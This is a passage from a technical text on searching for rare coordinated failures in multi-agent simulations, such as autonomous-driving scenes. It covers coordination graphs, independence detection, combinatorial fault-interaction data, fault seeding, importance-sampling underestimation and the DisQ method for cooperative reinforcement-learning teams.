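Even with all the pair solutions, a search for the most likely failure still has to pick one of 8 × 10¹⁶ joint disturbances at each step. Guestrin, Koller and Parr, in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, make such choices with a *coordination graph*. It has a node for each agent and an edge between any two agents that must coordinate directly. Their example has four agents and the value function

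Q = Q₁(a₁, a₂) + Q₂(a₂, a₄) + Q₃(a₁, a₃) + Q₄(a₃, a₄).

Agent 4 appears only in Q₂ and Q₄, so the algorithm finds agent 4's best action for each combination of actions by agents 2 and 3. It stores that action and records the resulting value in a table, e₄(a₂, a₃), which replaces agent 4 in the rest of the problem. The algorithm eliminates agents 3 and 2 in the same way, picks the best action for agent 1, and then looks up the other agents' best actions in reverse order.

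With seven options per agent, this takes 742 evaluations instead of 2,401. For 20 agents in a ring, it takes 6,230 instead of 8 × 10¹⁶. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the graph's *induced width*, the largest number of other agents that any one agent's stored reply depends on. In a ring, the induced width is two for any number of agents.

*Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019) uses neural networks to learn the terms, one for each agent's own action and one for each edge. Without edges, the method reduces to VDN, the additive method that undervalues actions that work only in combination. One edge can represent the earlier crash that requires two actors. Each disturbance subtracts 4.6 from the total, and the pair term adds 100 when both occur. A crash that requires three actors needs a term that covers all three.

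Adding every possible edge makes choosing actions hard again. *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs* (2021) points out that on a fully connected graph, even finding an action within a certain factor of the best is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. It therefore uses graphs without loops, which can be solved exactly and efficiently, and can choose a different one in each state. With 20 actors, a loop-free graph covers at most 19 of the 190 pairs at a time. The search has to pick the right 19 for the current state, and it may leave out two cars that look harmless separately.

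A search that samples failures, rather than looking for the single most likely one, can extend the earlier single-actor method without using the graph. At each step, it picks a pair with probability proportional to vᵢⱼ, draws that pair's joint disturbance from 49 options, and lets the other 18 actors follow the nominal model. Under the corresponding assumptions, this matches fusing by the sum of the vᵢⱼ. That sum counts each car's own risk 19 times but each pair's extra risk only once, so the search will find fewer coordinated failures than it should.

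### Letting the groups grow

An engineer can also start with single actors and form larger groups only where necessary. Standley (2010), in *Finding Optimal Solutions to Cooperative Pathfinding Problems*, did this for agents that must cross a grid without colliding. The method, *independence detection*, works as follows:

1. Put each agent in its own group and plan the best route for each group.
2. Simulate all the routes together until two groups conflict.
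3. Look for an equally short route for one of the two groups that avoids the conflict.
4. If there is none, or if the same groups have conflicted before, merge them and plan their routes jointly.
5. Repeat until no conflicts remain.

Standley tested this on 10,000 random grids with 2 to 60 agents, together with a technique that assigns moves to one agent at a time within each time step. The combination found an optimal solution in under a second in 90.45% of cases. The running time depended mainly on s, the number of agents in the largest merged group, and Standley fitted the time as 0.465e^(1.14s) milliseconds. Each agent added to that group therefore roughly triples the time. A group of five takes about 0.14 seconds, and a group of ten would take about 42 seconds if the trend continued.

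A failure search could merge two subproblems when a full run differs from their predictions. However, route conflicts appear as soon as the separate plans run together. Two cars that are harmless when disturbed alone produce no separate failures to replay, so the engineer would have to disturb both in the full scene to discover that they belong together. Standley's guarantee of optimality does not carry over either. It holds because joint planning can never beat the best separate routes, but disturbing two cars together can cause failures that neither causes alone.

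ScenGE, the method by Liu, Guo and colleagues, starts with one main adversary and then adds other vehicles to the group. It records the paths of ten background vehicles and scores how strongly each relates to the paths of the ego vehicle and the adversary. It then takes the four highest-scoring vehicles and changes 60% of each one's path, centred on the moment with the highest score. This scoring avoids testing all 210 possible groups of four, but it may overlook a vehicle that is dangerous only in combination with another.

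The team generated 800 scenarios per method and tested three learned drivers. ScenGE caused collisions in 82.0% of runs, compared with 75.1% for the best of five earlier methods. The paper's headline gain of 31.96% is the difference in percentage points from the average of all five. The collision rate fell to 78.6% without the goal of moving closer to the ego vehicle, and to 79.4% without the goal of blocking its view. The ablation on the number of background vehicles compares two, four and six but not zero, so it does not show how much the first two add to the main threat.

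### How many factors trigger a software fault

Searching pairs or triples of actors is enough only if few failures need larger groups. The best-known data come from ordinary software, where Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger a failure. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes, the number is two.

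One study analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing every pair of settings would have detected 97% of the faults, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. In an early web browser and web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. The planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe is closer to an autonomous vehicle than these systems are, because it worked without human intervention. Testing all pairs of its inputs found over 80% of two classes of planning bugs, but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

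*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the term *interaction rule* for the pattern in which most failures involve one or two factors and progressively fewer involve three or more. NIST recommends testing all combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance, but warns that this does not guarantee finding every defect.

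Such tests need relatively few runs because each run covers many combinations. Suppose that each of 20 actors can follow one of ten scripted manoeuvres. There are 190 × 100 = 19,000 combinations of two actors and their manoeuvres, but each run includes 190 of them, so 100 runs would be enough if no combination were repeated. Kuhn and colleagues cite a tool that needs 180 runs. According to NIST, the number of tests for combinations of t factors grows in proportion to vᵗ log n, where v is the number of values per factor and n is the number of factors, so adding manoeuvres increases the number of runs much more than adding actors does.

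With this approach, if actor 3 causes a crash early in a driving run, the run ends before actors 1 and 2 can interact. Separate pair subproblems avoid this. Making "no disturbance" the most common script reduces the problem but requires more runs.

The software numbers may not apply to groups of actors. Kuhn and colleagues warn that their approach may be less effective for real-time software and for faults that depend on sequences of events, and driving involves both. They also counted conditions rather than actors. One failure may need a single car to brake, signal and then accelerate, while another may need two cars to do one thing each. Some physical failures also need more than six actors, such as blocking a channel that takes ten ships to block. The data cover only failures that somebody noticed and could explain, and failures with many conditions are presumably harder to notice.

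### Reducing a failure to the actors it needs

An engineer can collect equivalent data for actors by simplifying the failures a search has found. The engineer takes one failing run, replaces one actor's disturbances with "none", and reruns the simulation. If the run still fails, that actor stays undisturbed. Otherwise, the engineer restores its disturbances. The engineer does this for each actor in turn, and repeats the rounds until removing any remaining actor's disturbances would make the failure disappear. For 20 disturbed actors, each round takes at most 20 reruns.

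The result is a set from which no single actor can be dropped, but it may not be the smallest such set. Suppose car 1 can cause the crash alone, and cars 2 and 3 can cause it together. If the engineer tries removing car 1 first, the crash still happens and the procedure ends with cars 2 and 3. Checking whether any one or two of the 20 actors are enough to cause the crash takes 20 + 190 = 210 reruns, and including triples brings the total to 1,350.

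Undisturbed actors may also contribute to the failure, like a parked truck that hides a pedestrian. To find such actors, the engineer repeats the procedure but removes actors from the scene entirely. A subproblem with one actor can reproduce the failure only if one actor is enough in this stricter sense. If the simulator has random events that the search does not control, each removal needs several reruns.

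The sizes of the resulting sets show what kinds of failure the search finds, but not what it misses, because a factored search may return only single-actor failures even when others are common. To measure what it misses, the engineer needs failures from ordinary simulation under the nominal model, where each kind occurs in its true proportion. In the left-turn scene, 10,000 ordinary runs give about 11 collisions. If each of the 11 needs only one car, coordinated failures could still make up as much as 24% of all failures, at 95% confidence. With 100 such collisions, from about 91,000 runs, the upper limit would be 3%.

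### Planting failures on purpose

When failures are so rare that ordinary simulation produces too few examples, an engineer can plant failures and count how many the search finds. Software testers call this *fault seeding*. For example, the engineer could alter the ego vehicle's program so that it ignores car 2 whenever car 1's turn signal is on. With either car alone, the altered program behaves as before, so the single-car solutions don't reflect the fault. If the search finds the fault, the information must have come from the full simulation.

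A simpler kind of planted failure has a known probability. Suppose a run counts as a failure whenever cars 1 and 2 both make a major slowdown in the same time step. With the left-turn study's disturbance probabilities, this happens in about 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ of 19-step runs. If car 3 must also do the same, the probability is 1.9 × 10⁻⁸. Planting either failure should raise the estimated failure probability by about the corresponding amount. A search that lets only one car deviate per step would find neither failure.

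Someone other than the engineer should plant several failures of each group size before anyone trains the learned correction, so that nobody tunes the search to find them. Each size needs its own planted failures because finding single-actor failures is weak evidence that the search can find those involving pairs or triples. If the search finds none of ten planted pair failures, its success rate on failures like these is probably below 26%. Real failures may be harder to find than the ones a person thinks of planting.

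### Why a missed failure lowers the risk estimate

A search that never reaches one kind of failure also underestimates the overall risk. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, state the condition for avoiding this. Let f(**x**) be 1 if disturbance sequence **x** ends in a failure and 0 otherwise (this f differs from the earlier distribution over failures). The true failure probability is

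μ = Σ f(**x**) p(**x**),

and the estimate from n runs under the proposal distribution q is

μ̂ = (1/n) × the sum of f(**x**) p(**x**)/q(**x**) over the n runs.

The average of this estimate equals μ if q(**x**) is positive for every failure that can occur under p. Suppose there are two kinds of failure, A and B, and that q covers A but gives B zero probability. Only sequences with positive q can appear in the runs, so the average estimate is

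E[μ̂] = Σ over A of q(**x**) × p(**x**)/q(**x**) = Σ over A of p(**x**) = μ − P(B).

The estimate is too low by exactly the probability of B. More runs will not correct this. They make the estimate converge to the wrong value and shrink the standard error, which depends only on the runs that took place.

A very small q causes nearly the same problem in practice. Suppose B has a true probability of 10⁻⁴ but occurs only once in a million runs under q. The estimate is still correct on average, but an engineer who makes 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of never seeing B, which makes the estimate too low. In the other 1% of cases, one run with a weight of around 100 adds 0.01 to the estimate, a hundred times too much.

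Lipkis and Agogino report that partly trained search policies consistently give underestimates. They also note that when two failures can follow from the same starting state, even an optimal policy for finding the most likely failure finds only the likelier one. A factored search could therefore miss a coordinated failure wherever a single car can cause a more likely one.

Their remedy is to mix the search's distribution with the nominal one. At each time step, the simulator draws from the nominal model with probability ε and otherwise from a version of it shifted towards failure. They tested this on an aircraft that lands in gusty wind and fails if it drifts too far to either side. The true failure probability was 4.023 × 10⁻¹³. After 10 million runs with ε = 0.05, the estimate was 3.253 × 10⁻¹³, which is 19% too low, with a standard deviation of 1.378 × 10⁻¹³. Plain Monte Carlo would need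 more than 10¹² runs on average to produce one failure. But the uncertainty is large. An estimate that missed every failure on one side would be about 2.0 × 10⁻¹³, which is also within 1.5 standard deviations of the true value.

Choosing afresh at each step whether to draw from the nominal model gives weak protection against missed failures, because almost no run is nominal throughout. If the probability of choosing the nominal model is 0.05 at each step, the chance of choosing it at all ten steps of a landing is 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. Choosing separately for each of many actors also makes fully nominal runs rare. The simulator should make one choice per run for all the actors, as in the mixture described earlier, to keep a useful share of ordinary runs.

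When Lipkis and Agogino combine several known failures, they choose one for each run. If one failure needs gusts to the left and another needs gusts to the right, mixing them within a run would make the gusts cancel out. An engineer could likewise choose one group of actors for each run. With 20 actors, each run would follow the nominal model, one of 20 single-actor policies or one of 190 pair policies. If 10% of runs were nominal and 45% were divided evenly among the pairs, 10,000 runs would give each pair about 24. The importance weights must use the probability of **x** under the whole mixture, not just under the policy that generated it.

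The ordinary runs also put an upper limit on what the search has missed. If 10,000 of them contain no failure, the total failure probability is below about 0.0003 at 95% confidence. One of Lipkis and Agogino's formulas for this limit is much looser and gives 0.024. If an ordinary run fails, the engineer can calculate how likely the search's policies were to generate it. A very low probability means the search has been missing that kind of failure.

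### When the tested agents disagree

The system under test may itself be a team, such as a group of cooperating robots. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) introduced DisQ, a method for such teams that compares the value estimates of the agents under test. Because DisQ does not disturb any actor or compare disturbances, it tests for poor cooperation within the team rather than for coordinated failures caused by several actors around it.

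DisQ is based on the idea that agents trained on a shared reward should have similar estimates of future reward. For each possible starting state, it takes each agent's highest Q-value and adds up the differences between all pairs of agents. It runs a test only if the total exceeds a threshold, which Gross and colleagues set at the 90th percentile of 25 trial states. When a test is skipped, the simulator only has to set up the starting state.

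They tested DisQ in four simple games, using both random starting states and difficult ones evolved by a genetic algorithm. A run counted as a failure if its reward was as low as those in about the worst 5% of random tests. The table shows the failure rate among the runs carried out in four of the 16 comparisons.

| Team under test | Random | Random + DisQ | Genetic | Genetic + DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
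| A speaker guides a listener, separate networks | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Two agents cover landmarks, separate networks | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Three agents cover landmarks, shared network | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| A knight and a wizard fight zombies, shared network | 5.2% | 4.6% | 5.7% | 5.2% |

DisQ ran only 11% to 39% of the tests. In the speaker game with separate networks, the genetic algorithm with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 runs, while the genetic algorithm alone found 2,691 in 25,000. DisQ therefore saves simulation time but can find fewer failures in total. With three agents and a shared network, DisQ made both methods worse.

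One reason is that agents can agree and still be wrong. Gross and colleagues checked two of the games for failures in which the disagreement never crossed the threshold during the run. With separate networks, these made up 18% of failures in the two-agent landmark game and 63% in the zombie game. With a shared network, they made up 74% and 85%. In many other failures, the agents disagreed only after the start, when DisQ no longer checks.

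A low reward does not prove poor cooperation, because one agent may have acted badly. In the two-agent landmark game with separate networks, the agents collided in 48% of failing runs and 22% of other runs. DisQ also needs each agent's own Q-values, which are unavailable in a black-box system and which many other learning methods do not produce.
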